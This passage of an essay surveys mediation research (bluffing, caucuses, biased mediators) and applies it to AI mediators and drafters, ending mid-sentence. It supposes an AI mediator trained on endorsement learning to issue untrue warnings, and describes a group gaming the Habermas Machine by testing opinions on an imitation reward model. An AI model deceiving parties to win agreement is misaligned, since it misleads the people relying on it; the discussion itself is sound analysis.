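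All of this assumes that people tell the mediator the truth. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) showed that a mediator who knows only what the parties tell her may add nothing to direct talks. A side with a reason to bluff its opponent often has the same reason to bluff the mediator, since she will pass on what it tells her.

Suppose, for example, that the union's limit is either 3.0% or 3.3%, and the employer's is either 3.4% or 3.1%. The possibilities are equally likely, and each side knows only its own limit. The mediator asks both sides for their limits and recommends the midpoint if the answers allow a deal. If they don't, she declares an impasse and the workers strike.

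| | Employer says 3.4% | Employer says 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| **Union says 3.0%** | 3.2% raise | 3.05% raise |
| **Union says 3.3%** | 3.35% raise | Strike |

A flexible union, whose real limit is 3.0%, does better on average by bluffing when it faces an honest employer. If the union tells the truth, it gets 0.2 or 0.05 points more than its limit, for an average of 0.125. If it claims that its limit is 3.3%, it gets either 0.35 points more than its real limit or a strike, which counts as zero, for an average of 0.175.

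A flexible employer has the same temptation. When both bluff, the workers strike even though any raise from 3.0% to 3.4% would have suited both sides. The risk of this keeps them from bluffing every time. If a flexible employer bluffs with probability $q$, honesty and bluffing are equally good for a flexible union when

$$0.2\cdot\frac{1-q}{2} + 0.05\cdot\frac{1+q}{2} = 0.35\cdot\frac{1-q}{2}$$

which gives $q = 1/2$. The same holds with the roles reversed. If each flexible side bluffs half the time, a quarter of the disputes between two flexible sides end in a needless strike.

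The mediator can do better by changing how she splits the gain. Suppose she still recommends 3.2% when both sides report flexible limits. When only one does, she recommends the stubborn side's limit, so the raise is 3.1% with a stubborn employer and 3.3% with a stubborn union. An honest flexible union now averages (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15 points above its limit. If it bluffed, it would average (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15, so it gains nothing by lying.

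This fix is fragile because it works only if the mediator knows which limits are likely and both sides believe that an impasse is final. A mediator can't make anyone strike, and two flexible sides that have both bluffed can resume talks the next morning, so bluffing is less risky than it appears in the table. Unlike the mediator in the example, real labor mediators can check a claimed limit against other settlements and the spokesman's reputation.

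### What people do in the other room

Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy (1988), in *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, recorded how people behave when their opponent leaves the room. They studied a center in Buffalo, New York, where trained volunteers mediated between neighbors, relatives, former lovers and others with a continuing relationship. Two observers attended 51 hearings and classified each statement in real time. Mediators held caucuses, or private meetings with one side, in 32 of the 49 hearings with usable data. The table compares joint sessions with caucuses in the 27 hearings that included both and had complete records of the disputants.

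| Share of disputants' statements containing | Joint session | Caucus |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile question | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Swearing or an angry display | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| An attack on the other's character | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Praise of oneself | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| A new proposal | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Information of any kind | 47.8% | 54.6% |

When mediators met each side in private, people shouted less and had more ideas than in joint sessions, though the drop in swearing and angry displays just missed the usual threshold for significance. They also shared more information. Most of that difference came from the last third of the hearings, when people in joint sessions had largely stopped explaining themselves.

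But people also used the caucus to praise themselves and criticize the other party, who was not there to answer. Welton and colleagues could not check which statements were true, though they suspected that many were not. Mediators praised both sides' positions about equally often in joint sessions, but in caucus they praised the complainant's position about three times as often as the respondent's, whichever of the two was in the room. That difference also narrowly missed statistical significance, and complainants may simply have had better cases. Another study, *Understanding the Interaction in Mediation Caucuses*, analyzed videotapes and also found that mediators gave their own opinions in private, which made it harder for them to appear neutral.

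The Buffalo study had no usable measure of whether caucuses led to better agreements. A follow-up by Welton, Pruitt and colleagues (1992), with 73 cases at two centers, found no relationship between caucusing and either the chance of agreement or its quality. However, mediators called caucuses more often when the disputants were hostile and had a history of escalation. If those cases would otherwise have gone worse than average, an equal result could mean the caucuses helped.

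The timing and purpose of private meetings, or caucuses, may matter more than their number. According to *Caucus with Care*, caucuses held before the first joint session made a settlement more likely, and they worked best when the mediator used them to build trust and did not push proposals. Mediators held these early caucuses least often in the most heated disputes, where they might have helped most. Caucuses during the mediation had much weaker effects, reducing personal conflict in family cases but not in labor ones.

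The evidence least favorable to private meetings, or caucuses, comes from small-claims cases in Maryland's district courts. Charkoudian and colleagues had observers record what mediators did, surveyed participants before and after mediation and again months later, and followed the cases in court records for a year. When a larger share of the session took place in caucus, participants were more likely to say that the mediator had pressured them or controlled the outcome, and less likely to be satisfied. Their consideration for the other person also tended to fall in the following months, and their cases were more likely to return to court for enforcement.

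The researchers did not assign caucuses at random, so part of the pattern may come from mediators separating people who already disliked each other. The pattern is still plausible, because someone who spends the session alone with a mediator hears each request for a concession as the mediator's own and never sees the other person give anything up.

### A mediator that only holds caucuses

The Habermas Machine is an extreme form of caucusing because its participants never meet. Tessler and colleagues call this "caucus mediation" in their later paper on the system. They expect people to be more open when they can give opinions anonymously and nobody they disagree with is watching. This could matter in the hospital dispute, where a resident who opposes abortion but has doubts about a strict policy might admit them to a machine sooner than to his neighbors.

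In surveys after the experiments, participants almost never reported feeling pushed toward a view, unlike people in Maryland, and most of the time they felt that they had influenced the result. But they were discussing public policy with strangers, whereas the people in Maryland had money at stake and a judge nearby. It would be surprising if people reported so little pressure from an AI mediator in a dispute over a real hospital policy.

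Human mediators also use the caucus to prepare for a joint meeting. In Buffalo, mediators tended to make new proposals in caucus in the middle of a hearing and in joint session near the end. The pattern was not statistically significant, but it makes sense that a mediator would test an idea on each side in private and then present it to both together, where each side sees the other accept it. The Habermas Machine does only the private testing, so its participants learn that a statement won but never see an opponent concede anything.

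*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that meeting privately leaves out the most useful part, because people come to understand each other's values through open disagreement and emotion. The Buffalo results make this hard to accept as a general rule, since some of what the caucuses removed was yelling and table-pounding. The objection is stronger for agreements that people must carry out together. If the hospital excuses nurses who object to abortion, their colleagues have to trust that the objections are sincere, and the nurses have to trust that nobody will punish them for objecting. A well-worded agreement doesn't give either group a reason for that trust.

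AI mediation does not have to keep people apart. Tessler and colleagues cite a Stanford platform on which software runs video discussions, which participants rated about as highly as discussions with a human moderator. A system could collect opinions and draft an agreement in private, then bring people together to review the draft.

### Checking the go-between

When a human mediator relays what the other side said in private, the listener cannot know whether the mediator has softened or misremembered it. But the parties can compare accounts later, and a mediator caught misleading people will struggle to find work in a field where most people know each other. An AI mediator could improve on this by keeping an exact record of what it received and what it wrote. However, participants in the Habermas Machine see only their own opinions and the finished statements, so they cannot tell whether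 a sentence they dislike came from another participant or from the language model.

An organizer could check a statement drawn from five people's opinions by reading them all, but Tessler and colleagues warn that with 1,000 people it is already hard to tell whether a statement rests partly on opinions the model made up. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, writing a statement for each group, merging these into ten statements and then merging the ten into one. A resident could check her own group's statement against what she wrote, then see how each merge changed it.

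They also suggest showing participants how the system expects them to rank the drafts, so that they can correct its mistakes. Each person would presumably need to see only the predictions about themselves, or the tool could reveal views that were shared in private. Many people may not correct the predictions, just as few users of the HABERMOLT site corrected the opinions that their AI agents wrote.

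An accurate record of what people said may still miss what they meant. In *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration*, Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2025) point out that most AI mediation systems work only from the topic and the positions people have stated. A human mediator also learns who defers to whom and how the group settled its last argument. In their study, 14 Wikipedia editors read a dispute on the site, summarized it and then reviewed an AI summary. The editors said the AI summaries often left out things that mattered within their community.

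### Who keeps the records

Human mediation stays confidential partly because little record of it survives. The mediator may take notes but can refuse to repeat what was said. American courts have supported federal labor mediators who refuse. In *NLRB v. Macaluso* (1980), a federal appeals court would not make a mediator from the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service testify about whether an employer and a union had reached a contract. His testimony might have settled the question, but the court decided that the mediators' reputation for impartiality mattered more.

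The Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that about a dozen US states have adopted, keeps most statements made in mediation out of court. It is unclear whether this protection would extend to sessions with an AI mediator, because the act defines a mediator as "an individual" who conducts a mediation, which seems to mean a human being. A court might still protect the session if a human mediator ran it and used the AI as an assistant.

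An AI system's operator may also hold a complete transcript, and a court can order a company to keep records that it meant to delete. In May 2025 a US court gave OpenAI such an order in a copyright case brought by news publishers. The order covered ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, even though none of those users was a party to the case. OpenAI had to keep saving such data until September.

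Many participants will worry more about the mediator's operator than about the courts. Suppose the hospital board runs the AI mediator itself, and a nurse writes that she will resign if anyone orders her to assist with an abortion. Hiding her name from the residents does not help her if her employer can read the files. The board could have an outside organization run the system, keep the opinions from the board and delete them on a fixed date. She would then have to trust that organization, much as a union negotiator trusts a mediator.

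The statement itself can also reveal a secret. If it says that some staff would resign, and only one of the group's five members works at the hospital, the other four will know who wrote that. A human mediator would probably notice the problem and ask the nurse what can be shared, but the Habermas Machine has no step for asking. Tessler and colleagues list privacy and who should run such a system among the questions they leave open.

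### Does it pay to exaggerate?

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes people state their views sincerely. Whether they have a reason to do otherwise depends partly on the aggregation rule. Suppose three residents rate two drafts of the hospital policy from 1 to 7, and their honest ratings are these:

| | Draft D | Draft E |
|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Resident 2 | 5 | 4 |
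| Resident 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4.33** | **4** |
| **Lowest** | **3** | **4** |

If the option with the highest average rating wins, D wins when everyone rates honestly. Resident 3 prefers E and can make it win by claiming to hate D and love E. If Resident 3 rates D 1 and E 7, the averages become 3.67 for D and 5 for E.

A rule that protects the least satisfied person is even easier to exploit. If everyone rates honestly, E wins under this rule because its lowest rating is 4. Resident 1 prefers D and can defeat E just by rating it 1. Max-min agreement, the measure used in the Israeli-Palestinian dialogue, has a similar weakness, because a group can defeat its second choice by voting against it.

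Rankings remove this temptation. Two of the three residents rank D first, so D wins, and resident 3 cannot rank E higher than first however strongly he feels. With only two drafts and a majority vote, nobody can gain by lying.

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting rule under which at least three drafts can win will sometimes let a voter gain by giving a false ranking, unless one person always decides. In the earlier election among five residents, text B won under the Schulze method. Residents 1 and 2 had ranked A first, B second and C last. If they both falsely rank B last, B loses to C by 4 to 1, but B still beats A, and A still beats C. The Schulze method then eliminates B and leaves A and C tied. The two residents might get their favorite, but they might also get C, their true last choice. They would also have needed to know how the other three would vote.

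That makes lying in a ranking risky, but with the Habermas Machine it is easier to exaggerate in the written opinions, which shape both the drafts and the predicted rankings. A resident who writes "I will never accept this" when she means "I would prefer something else" may shift all the drafts toward her view before anyone votes. She may benefit again in the critique round, because the revisions in the experiments gave minority views more than their proportional weight. The other members can limit the damage in the final vote by ranking a lopsided draft low, but they can only choose among the drafts they get.

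Human mediators have the same weakness. Welton and colleagues cite earlier research in which mediators tended to recommend solutions that favored whichever side argued more vigorously. But a labor mediator will meet the same negotiators again next year, and any who exaggerate lose credibility with her. The participants who used the machine mediator were anonymous, so they had no reputation to lose.

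Most people would not yet know how to manipulate such a system, and a clumsy attempt could backfire, but Tessler and colleagues expect some to learn through repeated use. An organized group might not need that experience, because the data from the original experiments are public. It could train an imitation of the reward model, test hundreds of AI-written opinions on it and give its members the ones that moved the result furthest. Tessler and colleagues recommend explaining the system openly to earn trust, but this would make such manipulation somewhat easier.

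They call for research on how often people would misstate their views, and for tests in which people deliberately try to game the system. One simple experiment would be to pay some participants according to how close the final statement came to their own position, pay others a flat fee, and compare what the two groups wrote.

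## Does a mediator have to be neutral?

People confide in a mediator, and criticize her drafts honestly, only if they believe she is not working for the other side. Professional codes protect that belief by requiring impartiality. The Idaho State Bar's *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), which follow a national code, require a mediator to withdraw if she cannot treat the parties impartially. The national code also forbids her to override the parties' choices for the sake of a higher settlement rate.

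The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) distinguishes impartiality from neutrality. A UN mediator should run a process that is fair to everyone, but she must also uphold the organization's principles and tell the parties what those principles are. She cannot endorse an agreement that grants amnesty for genocide or war crimes, even if both sides want one. A mediator at the county hospital would likewise have to reject a policy that broke the law on emergency treatment, however many residents liked it.

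### The mediator who did not testify

The Macaluso case, in which a court excused a federal labor mediator from testifying, began with a dispute in 1976. A union had won the right to represent workers at four stores in Tacoma and Seattle, and the mediator, Douglas Hammond, attended three bargaining meetings. The union's negotiators later testified that the second meeting had settled everything, and that the company president had agreed when one of them said "I think that wraps it up". The company's negotiators testified that there was no deal, and that the third meeting ended with the union side angry and threatening lawsuits.

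Hammond, the mediator, had been in the room, so the company asked for his testimony. The National Labor Relations Board refused to require it, believed the union and ordered the company to sign the contract. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in *National Labor Relations Board v. Joseph Macaluso, Inc* (1980). Hammond's agency had worked on 23,450 disputes in fiscal 1977, and the judges reasoned that whichever side lost because of a mediator's testimony would see the agency as unfair. For the same reason, they would not let mediators testify even about "objective facts".

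The company also argued that Hammond had no secrets to keep, since both sides had heard everything. The Ninth Circuit replied that the rule protects impartiality, not confidentiality. Even a neutral mediator can therefore lose the parties' trust by giving truthful testimony that helps one of them.

### Mediators with a side

In diplomacy, parties often accept a mediator who openly favors one of them. The political scientist Saadia Touval argued in 1975 that a mediator doesn't have to be impartial to be accepted or to succeed. In later work with William Zartman, Touval called leverage "the ticket to mediation". A mediator who can offer aid or threaten to end an alliance can win concessions that a neutral outsider cannot. Such a mediator may have the most influence over their own ally, which gives the other side a reason to accept their help.

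The United States was Israel's main backer when Sadat went to Camp David, and it had its own interests in the Sinai. After the 1973 war, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wanted Egypt to recover the peninsula because this would help draw Egypt away from the Soviet Union. Such motives made the United States far from neutral, but they also gave Egypt good reason to want it as a mediator.

Christopher Gelpi tested part of Touval's argument using cases of mediation by state leaders in international crises between 1918 and 1988. The side that started the challenge did worse when it was allied to the mediator, as one would expect if mediators restrain their allies. But many of these mediators were great powers, which could have used aid and threats to influence either side, so the alliance may not explain the result.

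### Why a neutral mediator's warning may be worthless

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) argues that bias could help even a mediator who can offer only information. In Kydd's model, a mediator advises one side on whether the other is ready to fight.

Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute 100 square miles, of which A holds 60 and B holds 40. If they fight, A has a 40% chance of winning all the land and B has a 60% chance. War would also do damage that A considers as bad as losing 30 square miles. B's equivalent figure is secret, and A knows only that it is between 0 and 40, with every value equally likely. B would rather fight than accept the present border if its figure is below 20, so there is a 50% chance that it would. A can give B some land to prevent a war, but does not know how much would be enough.

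Let $q$ be the chance that B would fight over the present border, and $g$ the land that A gives up, from 0 to 20 square miles. Then

$$P(\text{war}) = q \cdot \frac{20 - g}{20}$$

A chooses $g$ by weighing the land against this risk. The mediator has her own information about B, perhaps from an intelligence service, and it is right 60% of the time. If A trusts her, it gives up 18.3 square miles when she says B will fight and 10 when she says B will not.

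| What the mediator has learned | What she tells A | Land A gives up | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| B probably won't fight | B won't fight | 10 | 20% |
| B probably won't fight | B will fight | 18.3 | 3.3% |
| B probably will fight | B won't fight | 10 | 30% |
| B probably will fight | B will fight | 18.3 | 5% |

No matter what she has learned, a mediator who wants only peace will say that B is ready to fight, because this always lowers the chance of war if A believes her. A can work this out, so it ignores her. It relies on its own estimate and gives up 15 square miles, which leaves a 12.5% chance of war.

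A mediator who also wants A to keep its land has a reason to be honest. When B probably won't fight, telling A so lets it keep more than eight additional square miles, and she may think this worth the extra risk of war. If war is as bad for her as it is for A, she is honest when she values each square mile A keeps between 0.78 and 1.38 times as much as A does. Below that range she exaggerates the danger, and above it she hides the danger even when B will probably fight. A believes her when she advises it to concede land because she would prefer that A keep it.

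That range is so close to A's own preferences that the mediator sounds more like A's adviser. Kydd acknowledges this but replies that real mediators often give such advice. In the model, she also has her own source of information, which the mediator in the wage dispute lacked.

Honest mediation does not always make war less likely, either. In the example, the honest mediator's two cases carry risks of 20% and 5%, which average 12.5%, the same as with no mediator. In an earlier draft of the paper, Kydd (2002) calculated how this changes with B's highest possible cost. If that maximum were 70, honest mediation would cut the chance of war from 29% to 21%. If it were 30, mediation would raise the chance from zero to about 3%, because A would have conceded everything necessary without a mediator, but now the mediator sometimes tells A that it can hold back.

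Kydd illustrates the model with two real warnings. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade during NATO's bombing campaign. According to a Russian source, the Russians told Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

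Haig privately sympathized with Britain, so the Falklands case shows that people may distrust a mediator who favors their opponent, but not how they would respond to a neutral one. Chernomyrdin fits the theory better because Russia was friendly with Serbia. However, some historians doubt that Russia still sided with Milosevic by then, or that the threat of invasion mattered much.

### Vouching for both sides

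A mediator may also have to persuade each side that the other will keep its word. Kydd (2006) found that strong bias is harmful here, which seems to contradict the earlier paper.

In a hypothetical case, two militias, C and D, will disarm only if each trusts the other. The mediator thinks there is a 30% chance that D will keep its word. If she vouches for D, then C disarms, and D either disarms too or attacks. If she warns C about D, neither militia disarms. She values disarmament by both at 1 and a continued standoff at 0.

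- If she wants only peace, a betrayal is no worse to her than a standoff. Vouching is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so she vouches.
- If she favors D and values D's victory at 0.5, vouching is worth 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, so she vouches.
- If she values a betrayal by either side at −1, vouching is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so she warns C.

If D's chance of keeping its word were 80%, the last mediator would vouch for it too, since 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. She is the only mediator whose assurance depends on what she knows, so only her assurance is worth hearing. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), an earlier draft, calls such a mediator "exploitation averse", meaning that she prefers no deal to one that either side will betray. Someone who favors a moderate settlement would often have this preference, unless she fears war so much that she would say anything to stop it.

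The two papers disagree about bias because the mediator has a different job in each, though in both she fails if she wants only peace. In one, she has to persuade one side to concede, which is easier if she shares that side's wishes. In the other, she has to reassure both sides, so she must be unwilling to sacrifice the interests of either.

Having a reputation to protect can partly solve this problem. Kydd cites the private judges at medieval trade fairs, who kept records of merchants accused of cheating and would have lost business if they had vouched for cheats. President Clinton had less to lose at Camp David in 2000, because he was unlikely to mediate anything comparable again, and success would have brought him enormous rewards.

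Both models also assume that mediators lie whenever it suits them. A mediator who refuses to lie has no credibility problem once people know it. When George Mitchell began mediating in Northern Ireland, he told the parties that his only interest was to be helpful. Under the models, nobody should believe a mediator with only that interest, yet the talks he chaired produced the 1998 peace agreement. Perhaps he cared about more than he said, or perhaps the parties decided that he was honest.

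### What the statistics show

According to Isak Svensson's *Research on Bias in Mediation* (2013), mediators biased toward the government were especially good at getting settlements in internal conflicts from 1989 to 2003. This may be because governments fear that rebels, once recognized, could misuse their new position, and trust a friendly mediator to guard against this.

Peace agreements brokered by biased mediators more often included power-sharing, the return of displaced civilians and security guarantees from outside countries than those brokered by neutral mediators. Mediators who favored rebels did best at securing political power-sharing and security guarantees, while those who favored governments did best at securing regional power-sharing and amnesties for the government side. Svensson admits that such amnesties may protect people who violated human rights.

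Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, argues that neutral mediators get involved mainly to end the war, so they have a reason to rush an agreement even if its quality suffers. Biased mediators insist on terms that protect the side they favor. Svensson's argument is close to Kydd's criticism of mediators who want only peace, but he reached it from the texts of agreements instead of a model.

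Other evidence also favors mediators with ties to the parties. Burcu Savun's *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success* (2008) linked mediators' success in international disputes to both their knowledge of the parties and their bias. A study of 364 mediation efforts since 1945, which Kydd cites, found that mediators from the same bloc as the parties tended to do better.

Svensson's 2013 review gives the direction of these differences but not their size. Kydd cites Barbara Walter's finding that governments and rebels were 39% more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than without one. Having a mediator could matter more than whether the mediator is biased.

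All of these comparisons are weakened by the fact that nobody assigns mediators to conflicts at random. Bernd Beber's *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (2012) addresses this problem. Suppose that every mediator settles 75% of easy conflicts and 25% of hard ones. If neutral mediators handle 20 easy conflicts and 80 hard ones, they settle 35 out of 100. If biased mediators handle 80 easy conflicts and 20 hard ones, they settle 65. The biased mediators look almost twice as good, although they are no better at mediating.

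Either neutral or biased mediators could look more effective than they are because of which conflicts they mediate. Svensson and a colleague found that parties to civil wars accept mediation only in the most costly conflicts, so mediated wars are unusual. Mediators from inside the affected society reach settlements more often than outsiders, but they tend to take the easiest cases. Statistical controls help only if researchers can measure how difficult the conflict already was when the mediator arrived.

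Scholars also disagree about what bias is. Kydd defines an unbiased mediator as one who is indifferent among settlements. Robert Rauchhaus calls a mediator neutral if her preferred outcome lies between the two sides' offers, and finds that such a mediator can be credible. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam find that biased mediators are not credible, but the biased mediators in their model want one side to win and do not care what the war costs. As Kydd points out, these results can all be true at once. In all three models, a mediator who cares only about peace is ineffective.

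In Svensson's data, a mediation team counts as biased if any one of its mediators is biased. A joint success by a neutral UN envoy and a partisan neighboring state therefore counts in favor of bias, though the combination may have been what worked. Menninga (2023) argues in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* that teams with friends on both sides are especially effective because they calm the fears of both rebels and governments. *Leanings and Dealings*, a study of civil war mediation by international organizations from 1975 to 2004, similarly found that organizations whose members had supported both sides did better than those whose members had stayed out of the conflict.

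According to an essay on E-IR, an international relations website, research favoring biased mediators measures success too narrowly, by whether the parties sign a deal or by what the deal contains. A powerful mediator can quickly force the parties to sign, while work on their relationship may take longer to show results. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to AI experiments that measure success by whether people endorse a statement minutes after reading it.

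### Whose story comes first

A mediator with no preference about the outcome can still influence it through ordinary choices, such as who speaks first. *Practice and Paradox* (1991), Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin's study of community mediation sessions, found that the first story tended to set the terms of the discussion. The second speaker's account became a defense against the first speaker's accusations, and agreements tended to address the problem as the first speaker had described it.

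*Disputing neutrality when mediation empowerment is perceived as bias* examines a videotaped small-claims hearing in which a disputant accused the mediator of bias. Doreen spoke first and accused Sheila, a former friend, of violence and illegal activity. When the mediator asked Sheila to respond, she began by answering Doreen's version of the facts. The study traces the perception of bias to mediators' unequal use of techniques meant to help people, such as summarizing their stories or asking about their feelings.

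That diagnosis is more hopeful than Cobb and Rifkin's, because a mediator can learn to ask the second speaker for her own story from the beginning. Some of their results also have a simpler explanation, which is that the person who brought the complaint usually speaks first and, as in the Buffalo hearings, may have the better case. To separate the effect of speaking first from the strength of the case, a mediation center would have to choose the first speaker at random.

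Equal treatment may not look fair when one side is weaker. In Sri Lanka, Norway helped the Tamil Tigers, a rebel group, build the organization they needed to negotiate, and lost its reputation for impartiality as a result. Svensson sees no easy solution, since giving both sides the same help leaves the weaker one at a disadvantage.

An AI drafter also receives opinions in some order, and its instructions frame the question. "Should the hospital provide abortions?" and "Should the hospital protect unborn life?" can lead to different drafts from the same opinions. Unlike a human mediator, a program can start over without remembering its first attempt, so one way for an organizer to look for slant is to shuffle the opinions, reword the question and compare the drafts.

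### What carries over to an AI drafter

None of this research involved AI mediators, so we can only infer how it applies to them. The argument from leverage applies least. An AI drafter has no army to send and no aid to offer, so a bias toward one side would not help it get that side to accept an agreement. But its operator may have leverage. If the US government ran a drafting system in peace talks, delegates would study each draft for signs of what Washington might reward. If a county hospital's board ran the system, nurses might endorse a draft because the board employs them.

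A system trained to maximize agreement resembles Kydd's mediator who wants only peace. Suppose developers reward an AI mediator whenever both groups endorse its text, and it warns opponents of abortion that the other group will walk out unless the hospital pays for patients' transport. If warnings like this make both groups more likely to endorse the text, training will make them more common whether or not they are true. Residents who understand the training should then ignore the warnings, including the accurate ones.

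The resemblance is weaker for the Habermas Machine because it sends no messages about how firm the other side is. Participants see a statement and can judge whether they agree. An AI mediator that chats with the parties, like the one in the jersey dispute, has far more opportunity to mislead them. But even a system that only writes drafts could share the fault that Svensson sees in neutral mediators, if its training rewards quick agreement but not terms that protect people later.

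Developers could reduce the problem by changing what they reward. Kydd's trustworthy mediator prefers no deal to a deal that one side will betray. A comparable AI system would lose points when people endorse a text and later say it misled them, and gain points for correctly reporting that no agreement is possible. Developers would have to follow up with people weeks or months later, which is slower and more expensive than asking for an immediate rating.

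Software also has an advantage over human mediators because it could follow a fixed rule even when a human would break it. Economists have long studied a hypothetical mediator that takes in private messages and issues recommendations by such a rule. Kydd considers this unrealistic for diplomacy. To keep people honest, the mediator must sometimes let a conflict happen even when it has enough information to prevent it, and a human would give in and prevent it. If a program were the mediator, the parties would still have to believe that nobody will restart it with different instructions, and a language model's behavior is much harder to verify than a voting rule.

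Outside inspection might make an AI mediator more credible. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic countries make more credible mediators partly because their press is more likely to expose a lie. Auditors could expose an AI mediator's lies by comparing what it learned from each side with what it told the other. Judging the mediator by results would be less reliable because, as Kydd observes, if one side concedes and no war follows, nobody finds out whether the opponent would have fought.

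The research on balanced teams suggests giving each side its own AI adviser alongside the shared drafter. If the advisers only criticized the common text, the parties could keep single-text drafting without trusting one system completely. A union might dismiss a shared system's claim that the employer has reached its limit, but believe it from an adviser the union had chosen, which had studied the employer's accounts. Viktor Chernomyrdin, Russia's envoy, played a similar role for Milosevic in the 1999 Kosovo negotiations.

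## How can an AI drafter be slanted, and how is slant measured?

A draft is slanted if it favors one side more than the participants' opinions explain. A human mediator's slant usually comes from her sympathies or whoever pays her. An AI drafter turns opinions into a text in several steps, and any of them can introduce slant, even if nobody intends it.

### Where slant can enter

The organizer's question can slant an agreement before any drafting begins. "Which abortions should the hospital perform?" assumes that the hospital will perform some, so every draft that answers it will too. For the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues had a language model write 10,000 questions based on 175 of their own, and kept about 5,500 after review, so a model helped decide what people would argue about before anyone gave an opinion.

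If the opinions a drafter reads first influence it more, a church or clinic that gets its supporters to write early will gain an advantage. Nobody appears to have tested this in an AI that drafts for groups. The nearest evidence is about which opinions an AI system repeats. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed by text chat how to divide real donations among three charities. In the larger of the paper's two studies, 225 groups each held one discussion without AI and one with each of two AI facilitators. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but the average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with one of them and 3.8 points lower with the other.

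From the transcripts, the facilitators seem to have repeated unusual proposals, which then became starting points for everyone else. The charity-by-charity analysis was exploratory, but a difference this clear (p < 0.001) is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants preferred the facilitated discussions and trusted them more, so an organizer can't count on participants to notice the slant.

The candidate drafts can also favor one side, even when the model has instructions to be faithful. For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while keeping the writer's meaning. A program scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). In one set of six topics, Google's Gemma 3 moved posts toward "in favor" on five, including abortion and feminism, and toward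 "against" on atheism. The other models had broadly similar slants.

These slants had a correlation of only 0.41 with the opinions the models gave when asked directly, and on atheism the two pointed in opposite directions. Asking a drafter for its opinion on abortion is therefore a weak test of how it will write about the subject. If all 16 of the Habermas Machine's candidates lean the same way, the winner will too. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper that the system did nothing to diversify the candidates except rule out exact duplicates.

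The reward model can also predict someone's preferences wrongly. In the earlier election among five residents, text B (no abortions, but transport to a clinic) beat text A (abortions, with objecting staff excused) by 3 votes to 2. Resident 3 had ranked B first. Suppose she writes in a dialect that the reward model handles badly, and it predicts that she prefers A. Then A beats both of its rivals by 3 to 2 and wins. The residents' real rankings may not correct this error, because residents see only texts that have already won a simulated election. Tessler and colleagues warn that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or another language. Their training data also included too few people over 65.

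The aggregation rule is the easiest part to inspect because anyone can redo the count, but any rule has to favor some drafts over others. In the earlier example with groups of 70 and 30 residents, counting approvals and max-min agreement selected different drafts.

Translation can slant a text after its wording is settled. In Spanish, *aborto* can mean a miscarriage as well as an abortion. If a hospital's compromise policy sends "every abortion" to an outside clinic, a Spanish-speaking resident may think the hospital will turn away women who are miscarrying. She might reject a text she would have accepted in English, and the organizer would count her as an opponent of the compromise.

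### One sentence in the instructions

The operator's instructions may be the most important source of slant, because a few words can change every draft. The "Explain this post" feature on the platform X uses the language model Grok to add context to users' posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran Grok with X's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. They ran each post five times and got three claims per run, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another language model judged which side each claim supported.

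For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After adjustment for the repeated runs, Grok's claims supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones, with a 95% interval of 9 to 38 points.

Grok's instructions contained four guidelines, and the researchers removed them one at a time. The third was "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is online slang for not caring who disapproves). Without it, the gap shrank by 20 points, and the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The guideline applies to posts on any subject, so a reader might not guess that it would favor one side on abortion.

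The posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, so the 24-point figure may not hold for other years or topics. The method is still useful for checking other drafters. For example, a hospital board could tell its drafter to "respect the sanctity of every patient's conscience", intending only courtesy, and get drafts that favor staff who object. The board could check whether the instruction caused the slant by removing it and running the same opinions again.

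### The Habermas Machine's own test

In the virtual citizens' assembly, the groups discussed the same nine questions separately, yet their opinions moved in the same direction on five.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
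| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence was strong for the first two and weaker for the rest. The better arguments may have won in every group, as Habermas's theory would lead one to hope, but the groups also shared a mediator, which might have pushed them all the same way.

To test for this, Tessler and colleagues needed to measure which side a text was on. They used a text embedding, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers (768 in this case) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question they embedded a sentence that agreed, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and one that disagreed. The line between the two is a scale, and any text's position along it can serve as its score. With "no" at 0 and "yes" at 1, the score is

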